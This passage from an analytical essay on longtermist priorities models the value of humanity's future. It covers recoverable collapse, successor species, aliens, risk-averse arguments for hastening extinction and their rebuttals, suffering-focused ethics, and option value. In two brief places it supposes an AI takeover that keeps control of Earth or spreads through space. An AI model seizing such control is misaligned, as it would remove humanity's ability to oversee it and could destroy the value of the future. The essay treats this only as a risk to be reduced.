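The values are shares of what the future would be worth if humanity were certain to survive this century without the government. Forming the government is the better choice if e is more than about four times r, because the government then lasts for less than a fifth of the expected future. An unchanged later risk therefore cancels out of the comparison only if the damage is permanent. If the damage can end, it matters more when later risk is high, because humanity may not last long enough to recover. Expecting lasting safety is thus a reason to worry less about a government that could fall, but not about a permanent one.

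MacAskill and Assadi propose that people work on "grand challenges", meaning events in which people's decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. The world government easily meets that threshold. One reader replied that maxipok is easier to coordinate around, because the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in. That is a serious obstacle to choosing a permanent constitution together, but less of one to some of the other measures MacAskill and Assadi suggest, such as a temporary ban on claiming resources in space or treaties that expire unless governments renew them. Rivals could accept these without agreeing on what should come later. A world government that had to seek renewal might also provide some of the same protection against bioterrorism with less risk of permanent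 damage.

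## A collapse that humanity, or a successor, may recover from

Most of the calculations so far treat a catastrophe as the end of all value. But survivors of a nuclear war might rebuild, and if every human died, another species or an alien civilisation might eventually use the resources that humanity left behind. Let R be the expected value that remains after a catastrophe, on the same scale as F, the value given survival. The S × F model then becomes

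V = S × F + (1 − S) × R

Raising S by a small amount d now adds d × (F − R) instead of d × F.

Suppose F is 0.10, survivors of a collapse have a 60 per cent chance of recovering, and the future of a recovered civilisation is worth 0.08. R is then 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.048, so preventing the collapse is worth 0.052 per unit of probability. Preventing extinction is worth 0.10 if nothing replaces humanity. The collapse is therefore about half as bad as extinction, and a programme against it is better than one against extinction if it removes about twice as many percentage points of risk. The collapse loses 52 per cent of expected value, so under Greaves's definition it is an existential catastrophe if the threshold is a 50 per cent loss, but not if it is 90 per cent.

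The philosopher Derek Parfit claimed that the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone is "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. Measured by long-run value, the first difference is R and the second is F − R. Parfit is right if R is close to F, but in this example the two differences are almost equal.

A positive R also strengthens the case for improving the futures that survive. If S is 80 per cent and F is 10 per cent, adding a percentage point to F is worth 8 times as much as removing a percentage point of extinction risk, and about 15 times as much as removing a percentage point of collapse risk.

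### Passing through the danger again

R depends both on whether survivors rebuild and on what happens to them afterwards. Arepo (2025) argues in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* that researchers have studied the first question and neglected the second. For example, MacAskill has put the chance of recovery from a severe collapse at 95 per cent or more with today's natural resources, and below 90 per cent without easily reached fossil fuels. If recovery is 95 per cent likely and the recovered future is as good as the one humanity lost, preventing the collapse is worth 0.005. If the recovered future is worth 0.08 instead of 0.10, preventing the collapse is worth 0.024, almost five times as much.

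A recovered civilisation may have worse prospects because it has to survive the invention of nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens a second time, and has fewer resources to do it with. Arepo compares resources to apples on a very tall tree. The first civilisation picks all the apples within 100 metres of the ground, so the next one needs longer ladders.

Some resources, such as fossil fuels and uranium, are gone once used. Others, such as phosphorus and copper, remain but become too scattered to collect cheaply. Scarcity slows technological progress, which prolongs the dangerous period and uses up still more resources.

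In Arepo's model, success means settling other stars and lasting for much of the remaining life of the universe. If the risk of collapse is r per year and a civilisation needs N years to pass from its first dangerous weapons to safety, its chance of success is (1 − r)ᴺ. Each collapse multiplies N by a constant called friction. With a friction of 4, a second civilisation needs four times as long as ours, and a third needs sixteen times as long.

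The essay's middle values are an annual risk of 0.3 per cent and a dangerous period of 155 years. Our civilisation has already survived about 80 of those years, counting from 1945, so at that risk it has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the other 75. The table gives the prospects after a collapse. The second column uses Arepo's formula. The last two also include the chances of third and later civilisations, on the assumption that survivors always recover.

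| Friction | Second civilisation's chance of success | Chance that some later civilisation succeeds | Cost of a collapse compared with extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no extra difficulty) | 63% | almost 100% | almost 0 |
| 1.4 | 52% | 84% | 13% |
| 2 | 39% | 50% | 44% |
| 4 | 16% | 16% | 81% |
| 16 | less than 0.1% | less than 0.1% | almost 100% |

Even without friction, having to pass through the danger again lowers the chance of success from 80 to 63 per cent, but little is lost if there is always another attempt. Friction is what makes a collapse nearly as bad as extinction, because it uses up the later attempts as well. The chance of recovery matters less. If survivors recovered only 90 per cent of the time, the loss would rise from 13 to 25 per cent at a friction of 1.4, and from 81 to 83 per cent at a friction of 4.

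Arepo concludes that people who care about the long-run future should work on preventing collapse almost as urgently as on preventing extinction. Conserving resources that several civilisations could use would also help. With the numbers above, lowering friction from 4 to 2 would raise the overall chance of success by 7 percentage points, compared with 17 points from eliminating the risk of collapse in our own civilisation. In the model, faster technological progress is also worth some added risk, since it shortens the dangerous period. Finishing the remaining 75 years a tenth sooner would offset a rise in the annual risk from 0.3 to about 0.33 per cent.

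### How much harder rebuilding would be

These conclusions depend on friction, which Arepo thinks is extremely hard to estimate even to within orders of magnitude. The other inputs are nearly as uncertain. The 155 years come from a forecast of when people will have a self-sustaining colony on Mars, which falls far short of settling other stars. The shortest period in the essay, 120 years, is based on doubling Elon Musk's estimate for such a colony, and the longest, 360 years, comes from asking five people. In an earlier, more detailed model, Arepo guessed the inputs and estimated that falling back to pre-industrial technology would be 44 per cent as bad as extinction with pessimistic guesses and 17 per cent as bad with optimistic ones.

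Friction might be below 1 at first. Luisa Rodriguez and Carl Shulman have suggested informally that survivors could find rebuilding at least as easy as we found building, because our cities would be full of refined metal. Arepo replies that this would help only once and only for a while. Much of the metal would corrode within about 500 years. Recycling also loses some metal each time. If 5 per cent were lost every decade, half would be gone after about 130 years. Salvage could therefore help people who rebuild within a century or two a lot, but it would do little for a third civilisation.

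In a comment on the essay, Michael Dickens pointed out that the apple tree parable is mostly an argument about recovery. If people have rebuilt the tall ladders, they can reach the high apples again. Arepo conceded the point, but suggested that progress might slow once the new civilisation runs out of knowledge left by the old one and has to make its own discoveries. This is possible, but it is a weaker claim than the parable suggests, and it is no reason to expect a friction as high as 4 or 16.

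Dickens also doubted that the model shows collapse and extinction to be similarly important, since the result depends on the numbers used. Arepo replied with a rough estimate that put the annual risk of collapse at 1 to 2 per cent, which makes the chance of a collapse within twenty years 18 to 33 per cent. If a collapse removed a tenth of humanity's chance of success, the expected loss would be 2 to 3 per cent of the value of the future. That is less than Ord's estimate of one in ten for artificial intelligence, but more than his one in a thousand for nuclear war. Most of the difference from Ord's nuclear war figure comes from Arepo's annual risk, which is several times higher than the published estimates that Arepo cites for nuclear war and pandemics.

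### A wiser society

A collapse might instead teach people to be careful. Charlie Guthmann, another commenter, suggested that a society with few non-renewable resources would have to live more sustainably, and that this might make it less likely to destroy itself. But he also said that old nuclear weapons might still work while the new society was rebuilding, which could make it more likely to destroy itself.

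In the model, the survivors would need to be wiser than we are to match our chance of success. With no friction, a second civilisation faces 155 dangerous years, compared with our remaining 75, so it has to halve the annual risk. With a friction of 4, it faces 620 dangerous years and has to cut the annual risk to about an eighth of ours. If rebuilding took centuries, the people who reinvented the dangerous weapons would know about the collapse only from history, so it is hard to be confident that they would be eight times safer.

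The recovered society might also have better values. In the opening example, where recovery is 60 per cent likely, R exceeds F if the recovered future is worth more than 0.167. The collapse would then raise the expected value of the long-run future, although this leaves out the billions of people it would kill. A recovered civilisation would have to do two thirds better than ours to offset the chance of no recovery. Nobody has given evidence for an improvement of that size, and a harsher life after a collapse could easily make people's values worse.

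### A later species on Earth

If *Homo sapiens* alone died out, another species might develop a civilisation. In the supplement for Forethought, MacAskill and Trammell think this more likely than not, since Earth will remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years. If the chance is 60 per cent and the new civilisation's future would be as good as ours, R is 0.06 and preventing human extinction is worth 0.04 instead of 0.10. If its future would be half as good, preventing human extinction is worth 0.07.

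This applies to a pandemic that kills only humans, but much less to a disaster that also kills most other large animals. It does not apply to an AI takeover if the AI keeps control of the Earth.

MacAskill and Trammell treat the possibility of a later intelligent species as a reason to raise S, because their model measures the value of all intelligent life from Earth. Suppose existential risk is 20 per cent, and pandemics of this kind account for 5 percentage points of it. If there is a 60 per cent chance that a successor would emerge after such a pandemic, S rises from 80 to 83 per cent. If F stays at 10 per cent, the shortfall in F becomes 44 times as large a problem as the shortfall in S, up from 36 times.

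Estimates of the probability of a successor rest on very little evidence. Vasco Grilo starts from the 66 million years since the last mass extinction and doubles this to get an average wait of 132 million years for a new intelligent species. If Earth stays habitable for a billion years, the chance that none appears is only about 0.05 per cent. Arepo objects that Earth may become unsuitable for intelligent life within 100 to 500 million years, which raises that chance to between 2 and 47 per cent. Human intelligence may also have been an evolutionary accident. The fact that it evolved once on Earth is little evidence of how likely it was, because nobody would be here to ask the question if it had not.

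### Aliens who would use the same resources

MacAskill and Trammell put the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe, if no intelligent life from Earth did, at about even. They argue that this lowers F. Let f be the expected value of our future if there are no aliens and f\* the value of the best feasible one, so that F = f/f\*. Let A be the share of our resources that aliens would use, in expectation, if we were absent. MacAskill and Trammell assume that the two civilisations would split the contested resources evenly and use them equally well on average, and that value is proportional to resources. Their adjusted figure is

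F = (f − fA/2) / (f\* − fA/2)

The term fA/2 is the value that aliens would have created with the half of the contested resources that we take from them. But the formula does not seem to follow from the assumptions, because it leaves out the half that we give up to the aliens. We would use only 1 − A/2 of the resources, creating f × (1 − A/2), and would cost the aliens fA/2. The difference we make is therefore f × (1 − A). In the best feasible future it is f\* × (1 − A/2) − fA/2, which gives

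F = f(1 − A) / [f\*(1 − A/2) − fA/2]

If A is 1, aliens would use everything as well as we would, so our existence should make no difference. The corrected formula gives zero, while the original gives half of f. The correction is small at more moderate values. For example, if f is 10 per cent of f\* and A is 50 per cent, F falls to 7.7 per cent under the original formula and 6.9 per cent under the corrected one.

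We can't tell from a lower F alone which work is more valuable, because the benchmark changes too. The table therefore gives the gain from one percentage point of each kind of work, as a percentage of the best feasible future without aliens. S is 80 per cent and f is 10 per cent. The AI in the second row would create nothing of value but would take as much from the aliens as we would.

| One percentage point of | A = 0 | A = 50% | A = 90% | A = 100% |
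|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less extinction risk | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Less risk of a worthless AI spreading through space | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.055 | 0.05 |
| Higher value from the resources we use | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Aliens weaken the case for preventing extinction much more than the case for using our resources well. If A is 50 per cent, a point of improvement is worth 12 times as much as a one-point reduction in extinction risk, instead of 8 times. It is still worth 8 times as much as a one-point reduction in AI takeover risk, whatever A is, because aliens reduce both gains by the same proportion.

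### Whether our existence is nearly neutral

Maxime Riché goes further with the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis, that the universe loses little if humanity never settles space, because other civilisations would take most of the resources we would have used and create about as much value with them. Riché's best guess is that they would recover 84 per cent of the resources, and he assumes that they would create 90 per cent as much value with each unit. Together, these figures imply that they would replace about 75 per cent of the value we would have created, so preventing extinction is worth only a quarter as much as usual. If F is 0.10, R is 0.075 and preventing extinction is worth 0.025. A point on F is then worth 32 times as much as a point of extinction risk.

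In MacAskill and Trammell's terms, recovering 84 per cent of the resources we actually get corresponds to an A of about 91 per cent, far above their even odds. The figure is higher mainly because Riché uses evidential decision theory. If the universe is large enough to contain exact copies of us, our choice is evidence of what they choose. A universe with more civilisations generally contains more copies, until civilisations start to crowd each other out, so Riché gives such universes more weight. Under causal decision theory, which ignores the copies, other civilisations would recover at most 50 per cent of the resources on one model of how common they are, and at most 1 per cent on another. Preventing extinction would then keep at least 55 per cent of its value on the first model and at least 99 per cent on the second.

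The 90 per cent figure is more speculative. Riché starts from the principle that, without evidence to the contrary, we should expect humanity to be typical. He adds that evolution and economic competition may favour similar traits everywhere, such as the ability to cooperate. But we have observed only our own civilisation, and he acknowledges that we can hardly predict even our own descendants' values.

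One reader objected that we can influence what humans do with the future but not what aliens do with theirs. Riché answered that his hypothesis concerns how good the two futures are in expectation, not how much we can change them. That is a fair reply, but the objection still matters for priorities, because preventing extinction is worth more if humanity can improve its own future. For example, if people raised F from 0.10 to 0.20 while R stayed at 0.075, the value of preventing extinction would rise fivefold, from 0.025 to 0.125.

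## A future that may be worse than extinction

The expected value of the future can be negative even if the future will probably be good. Suppose that if humanity survives this century, it has a 70 per cent chance of a good future worth 1, a 29 per cent chance of one worth 0 and a 1 per cent chance of one worth −100. Extinction is worth 0. The expected value of the future given survival, F, is then 0.7 − 1, or −0.3. If the chance of surviving, S, is 80 per cent, raising it to 90 per cent lowers the expected value of the future from −0.24 to −0.27.

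Now suppose people halve the chance of the worst future, shifting half a percentage point of probability to futures worth nothing. F rises to +0.2. Raising S from 80 to 90 per cent then adds 0.02 instead of subtracting 0.03, so reducing the chance of the worst futures can also make preventing extinction beneficial rather than harmful.

A later risk of extinction can only bring the value of surviving today closer to zero, but a later risk of a terrible future can make it negative. In this example, that happens if the chance of a terrible future is more than 0.7 per cent. Two people who put the chance at 0.6 and 0.8 per cent should both want to reduce it, but they will disagree about whether preventing extinction does good or harm, and it is hard to imagine evidence that could show which of them is right.

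### Two charities and four futures

The example relies on a future a hundred times as bad as a good future is good. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew reaches a similar result without that assumption by changing the decision rule. He considers four futures and measures their value in years of extraordinarily happy life.

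| Future | What happens | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | Ten billion people live wonderful lives for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | Humanity has a long mediocre future or a shorter happy one | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinct | Humanity dies out within a century | 10⁴ | 1% |
| Long miserable | Ten billion people suffer constantly for a billion years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

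A donor can do nothing or give to one of two charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. (Pettigrew writes one in 10,000 in the text but uses one in 100,000 in his formulas.) The probabilities of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion, so giving to the Happy Future Fund also makes the long miserable future slightly more likely.

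Donating to the Happy Future Fund clearly has the higher expected value. The long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the long miserable one, and a donation to the fund adds about a billion years of extraordinary happiness in expectation, while one to the Quiet End Foundation removes about as much. For comparison, Pettigrew estimates that saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness adds about 7,000 years of life.

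### A rule that is averse to risk

Pettigrew denies that a consequentialist has to maximise expected value. He gives the example of a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. At one reserve she is sure to see 49 new species, and at another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, 50, but it seems reasonable to choose the first.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* allows this choice. For three outcomes worth u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, it is

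u₁ + R(p₂ + p₃) × (u₂ − u₁) + R(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function R of the probability of doing at least that well. If R(x) = x, the result is the ordinary expected value. If R(x) = xᵏ with k > 1, uncertain improvements count for less, and the person is risk-averse. With k = 1.5, an even chance of an improvement gets a weight of 0.35 instead of 0.5, so the birdwatcher prefers a guaranteed 36 species to the gamble.

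The next table shows the contribution of each of the four futures under this rule if the donor does nothing, with k = 1.5. Contributions are in trillions of years of extraordinary happiness.

| Future | Contribution to expected value | Weight under the risk-averse rule | Contribution under that rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | +100 | 1 in 32 million | +0.32 |
| Middling | +0.10 | about 98.5% | +0.10 |
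| Extinct | almost 0 | 1.5% | almost 0 |
| Long miserable | −1 | 1 in 6.7 million | −1.5 |
| Total | +99.1 | | −1.09 |

The risk-averse rule ranks the Quiet End Foundation best and the Happy Future Fund worst. Donating to the first is worth about nine million years of happiness, and donating to the second loses the same amount. Pettigrew gives this ranking for values of k above 1.5, though with his numbers it already holds above about 1.41.

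The reversal happens mainly because the rule gives less weight to the long happy future, although the rule is usually described as giving more weight to bad outcomes. It makes the weight of the long happy future 316 times smaller, and that of the long miserable future only one and a half times as large. Pettigrew calls this level of risk aversion moderate, which is fair for an even chance, but at long odds it is extreme. Someone who applied the rule to saving lives would rather save one person for certain than take a one in 100,000 chance of saving ten million. The rule would favour preventing extinction if the long happy future had a better than one in 10,000 chance and the long miserable one were still a hundred times less likely.

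The ranking also depends on Pettigrew giving the middling future a very low value, equivalent to only ten years of wonderful lives for ten billion people. If humanity lasts the full billion years, an average year of life in that future is worth about as much as a third of a second of life in the long happy one. Raising the figure from ten years to about seventy would reverse the ranking at k = 1.5, and raising it to about a hundred would reverse it at k = 2. In an earlier draft, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), Pettigrew's middling futures include one in which people live wonderful lives for a thousand years. A risk-averse donor who thinks the most likely future is even modestly good therefore has little reason to accept his conclusion.

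Pettigrew accepts that art, science and other achievements might make a happy future better without making a miserable one any worse, and that this could favour the Happy Future Fund. With his numbers, the long happy future would have to be about three times as valuable for this to happen at k = 1.5, and about nine times as valuable at k = 1.6.

### Whose attitude to risk counts

Pettigrew also argues that people who are not risk-averse should choose as if they were. He imagines a climber leading seven others on a rope. They all agree on how likely each outcome is and how good it would be, but three of the eight are cautious enough to want to turn back, and the leader has no time to ask the others. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. He concludes that when a choice could harm other people, the preferences of the more cautious among them should get more weight. Most people are risk-averse,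 and future people probably will be too. If so, even a donor who enjoys taking risks should support the Quiet End Foundation.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that the climbing case supports this, because a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent would also explain why the leader should turn back. The same duty would explain why a surgeon may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, without first finding out how the patient feels about risk.

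They also show that deferring to future people may be impossible, because our choices affect who will exist and what they will be like. Suppose a woman can have a child now or a different child in ten years. The first would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up to be cautious. The second would certainly have a satisfactory life, but would grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have made the other choice.

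These are good reasons to reject the claim that everyone must choose cautiously on behalf of future people, but they do not affect Pettigrew's argument as it applies to someone who is already risk-averse.

### Whether extinction is the best protection

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that humanity has better ways to avoid a miserable future than ending itself. People could work against permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. For any given reduction in the chance of misery, it is better to raise the chance of good and middling futures than the chance of extinction, however risk-averse one is.

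On Pettigrew's own numbers, extinction is an inefficient way to reduce the chance of misery. The Quiet End Foundation removes about a hundred-thousandth of a one in ten million chance of misery, or one in a trillion, along with the same fraction of the chance of every good future. At k = 1.5, a programme that turned miserable futures into middling ones would be as good as the Foundation if it removed only six millionths of the chance of misery. It would also raise expected value, whereas the Foundation lowers it by a billion years of happiness.

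Trying to hasten extinction might also make misery more likely. Most people will not voluntarily stop having children, and even the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement admits his plan would need everyone to comply. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think the realistic methods are violent or reckless, such as building weapons for a future world war or rushing the development of dangerous AI. If these failed to kill everyone, they could leave the survivors in a much worse world. With Pettigrew's numbers, the attempt does more harm than good if it raises the probability of a long miserable future by even one 17-millionth as much as it raises the probability of extinction.

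The case against the Happy Future Fund is just as fragile. If the fund's work also removed six millionths of the chance of misery, perhaps because preventing a war makes tyranny slightly less likely, a risk-averse donor would have no reason to avoid it. But such work could also make misery more likely. In his earlier draft, Pettigrew mentions research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to prepare for them, which might give someone the means to hold whole societies to ransom. Nobody can measure effects of a few parts in a million, so risk aversion supports direct work on the worst futures much more clearly than it supports either charity.

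### Killing people without their consent

Many people would reject the Quiet End Foundation for the simpler reason that it would have to kill people unless it could persuade everyone to stop having children. With eight billion people alive, raising the probability of extinction by one in 100,000 means 80,000 deaths in expectation. Someone who believes in a moral constraint against killing innocent people thinks such killing is usually wrong, even when it would lead to a better outcome.

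Pettigrew replies in the earlier draft that most moral theories allow people to override a right if enough is at stake. For example, he thinks most people would override someone's right to have a child if having the child would lead to immense misery for a large group. The stakes here are significant, since the donation prevents about ten million years of misery in expectation. But killing people is much harder to justify than preventing a birth, and here the justification would be a one in a trillion change in the chance of a miserable future. In expectation, the donation would also prevent a hundred times as much happiness as misery.

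A constraint against killing forbids hastening extinction but does not require anyone to prevent it. A risk-averse donor could therefore accept the constraint and still think the Happy Future Fund is worse than doing nothing. But according to the forum post *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, preventing extinction could be very cost-effective for the sake of people alive today, even if creating more happy people has no value. That would be enough reason to prevent extinction for someone who gives little weight to the distant future, but not for someone who thinks a billion years of misery could follow.

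### Giving more weight to suffering

On suffering-focused views, preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. One argument for these views is that nobody misses the happiness of people who never exist, but people who live in misery do suffer. Another is that one person's pleasure does not seem to make up for another person's torture. Some supporters give suffering more weight than happiness, while others think no amount of happiness can outweigh the worst suffering.

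These views can make F negative even if the worst future contains no more suffering than the good one contains happiness. Suppose the 1 per cent chance in the opening example is of a future worth −1 instead of −100. F is then 0.69 if happiness and suffering count equally, zero if suffering counts seventy times as much, and −0.3 again if it counts a hundred times as much. The good future may also contain some suffering. If it contains one unit of suffering for every 99 of happiness, a weight of 100 on suffering makes even that future worse than extinction.

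Some people think that creating a miserable person is bad but creating a happy one is neutral. They would give the good future no value, so F would be −1 in the original example. Anyone who thinks the most intense pain is much worse than the most intense pleasure is good might reach a similar conclusion. Pettigrew notes in his earlier draft that the Quiet End Foundation could then be the best choice by ordinary expected value. With the numbers he uses later, the long miserable future would have to be about a hundred times as bad as the long happy one is good for this to happen.

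Suffering-focused views support giving priority to preventing the worst futures. Suppose S is 80 per cent, and the worst future has a 1 per cent chance and contains as much suffering as the good future contains happiness. If suffering and happiness count equally, halving that chance adds 0.004, about the same as raising S by 0.6 percentage points. If suffering counts a hundred times as much, halving the chance adds 0.4, while raising S by 0.6 points subtracts about 0.002. Preventing the worst futures is good with either weighting, which is an advantage for someone who is unsure how much weight suffering deserves. But halving the chance of a terrible future may be much harder than raising S by 0.6 points.

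Someone who gives priority to preventing suffering need not want humanity to die out. Wild animals would go on suffering, and another species or an alien civilisation might create as much misery as we would. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh observe that someone who mainly wants to prevent great suffering may have a reason to delay extinction, because humanity might one day be able to prevent suffering elsewhere. The arguments against killing and against making misery more likely also apply.

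### Reasons to expect a good future

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, try to estimate the sign of F with all of these considerations in mind. They first consider adding up the welfare of all sentient beings alive today and projecting the total into the future. This total could well be negative, since there are far more farmed and wild animals than people, and many of them seem to suffer.

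They think this is a poor guide, because our descendants will have much more power to shape the world to their preferences. Most people care at least a little about others, and hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake. If future people are rich and technologically advanced, even mild concern for others might be enough to remove most of the suffering that people now cause or tolerate.

Many people dislike cruelty to animals, yet they pay for it on a vast scale through factory farming because it makes meat cheaper. Pettigrew warns that humanity may continue to give too little weight to animal suffering and might treat artificial minds the same way. Advanced technology could make cruelty unnecessary, for instance by producing meat without animals, but it could also create new kinds of beings that people find convenient to exploit.

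If the worst futures are much worse than the good ones are good, F may depend mainly on rare futures in which sadists or fanatics hold power. An argument about what most people want applies to typical futures, not these rare ones. In the opening example, raising the chance of a good future from 70 to 90 per cent would still leave F negative, at −0.1.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argue that work against extinction can improve the future in other ways. For example, better cooperation between countries makes smaller catastrophes less likely and may lead to better institutions. These improvements can matter more than the sign of F. With F at −0.3 and S at 80 per cent, raising S by one percentage point does harm on its own. But if the same programme also cuts the chance of the worst future from 1 per cent to 0.996 per cent, it does slightly more good than harm.

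In a response to the article, Pilz, Bergman and colleagues argue that the value of reducing extinction risk is very uncertain and could be negative in expectation. They are right that it is uncertain, but F is plausibly positive if we give happiness and suffering equal weight and think the worst futures are much less likely than good ones and not vastly more extreme. That conclusion is much less secure if we give suffering a hundred times as much weight as happiness.

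### Leaving the decision to better-informed successors

Even someone who thinks F might be negative could argue for survival on the grounds that extinction is irreversible. If humanity survives, later generations will know more about ethics and about what kind of future is coming, and can still choose extinction if that future looks bad. The benefit of keeping this choice open is called option value.

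Suppose that, in the opening example, our successors would recognise a fraction h of the terrible futures early enough to end them at a value of zero. F is then 0.7 − (1 − h), which is positive if h is more than 30 per cent. This seems a modest requirement for people who know far more than we do.

However, h has to hold in the terrible futures, which are probably terrible because the people in charge are indifferent to suffering or want it. Successors who make the right decision in 99 per cent of all futures may still make the wrong one in the 1 per cent that would be terrible. In that case, h is zero and F is still −0.3. But successors who are wise and powerful enough to end a bad future could usually make it good instead, so they would rarely need the option of ending it. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, a section of a philosophy master's thesis, presents this objection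 and notes that Brauner and Grosse-Holz also made it.

Even well-informed and decent people might keep a bad future going. In *A good exit*, Handfield argues that impartial reasons to prolong the human species will probably turn into reasons to end it sooner. But the last few generations will still have attachments and projects that give them personal reasons to continue. And once humanity had settled many planets, no single group could decide for everyone whether to end the species.

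A risk-averse decision rule can also undermine option value. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two inhabited planets, one of them ours, with a 70 per cent chance that both become utopias and a 30 per cent chance that both become dystopias. A utopia is worth 100 per planet and a dystopia −100. If the risk function is R(x) = x², the chance of utopia gets a weight of 0.49, so the gamble on one planet is worth 0.49 × 100 − 0.51 × 100 = −2, and an empty planet is better. Humanity can die out now and leave the other planet alone, which is worth −2, or it can wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting it prevent civilisation there too, and then die out.

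The rule puts the value of waiting at −15.5, although waiting seems better because it might remove the second gamble as well. Waiting halves the chance that the other planet becomes a utopia, from 70 to 35 per cent, and so reduces the weight of that outcome by three quarters, from 0.49 to 0.12. The chance of a dystopia also halves, but its weight falls only from 0.51 to 0.28. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this result is a good reason to reject the rule. But it means that someone who doubts the value of survival because of risk aversion cannot assume that waiting to learn more is the cautious choice.

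Option value is greatest when our successors mean well but have made a mistake, for example by failing to notice that some of their machines can suffer. They would probably want to correct the mistake rather than end civilisation, but could only do so if nobody had already locked in the institutions that caused it. If they could turn half of the terrible futures in the opening example into good ones, F would rise from −0.3 to about +0.2, and preventing extinction would again be worthwhile.
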